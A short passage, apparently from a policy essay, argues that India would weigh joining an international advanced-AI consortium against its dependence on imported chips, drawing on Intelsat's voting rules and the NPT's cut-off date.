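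India has no American defence guarantee and depends on imported chips, so refusing a bargain would hurt it more than it would hurt China. It might accept a share in a consortium if it could keep training its own models and gain votes as it grew. Intelsat's permanent agreement gave each country one vote in its assembly and used weighted votes elsewhere. A treaty that reserved advanced AI for the two countries that led in 2026 would deny India senior status, as the NPT's cut-off date did.
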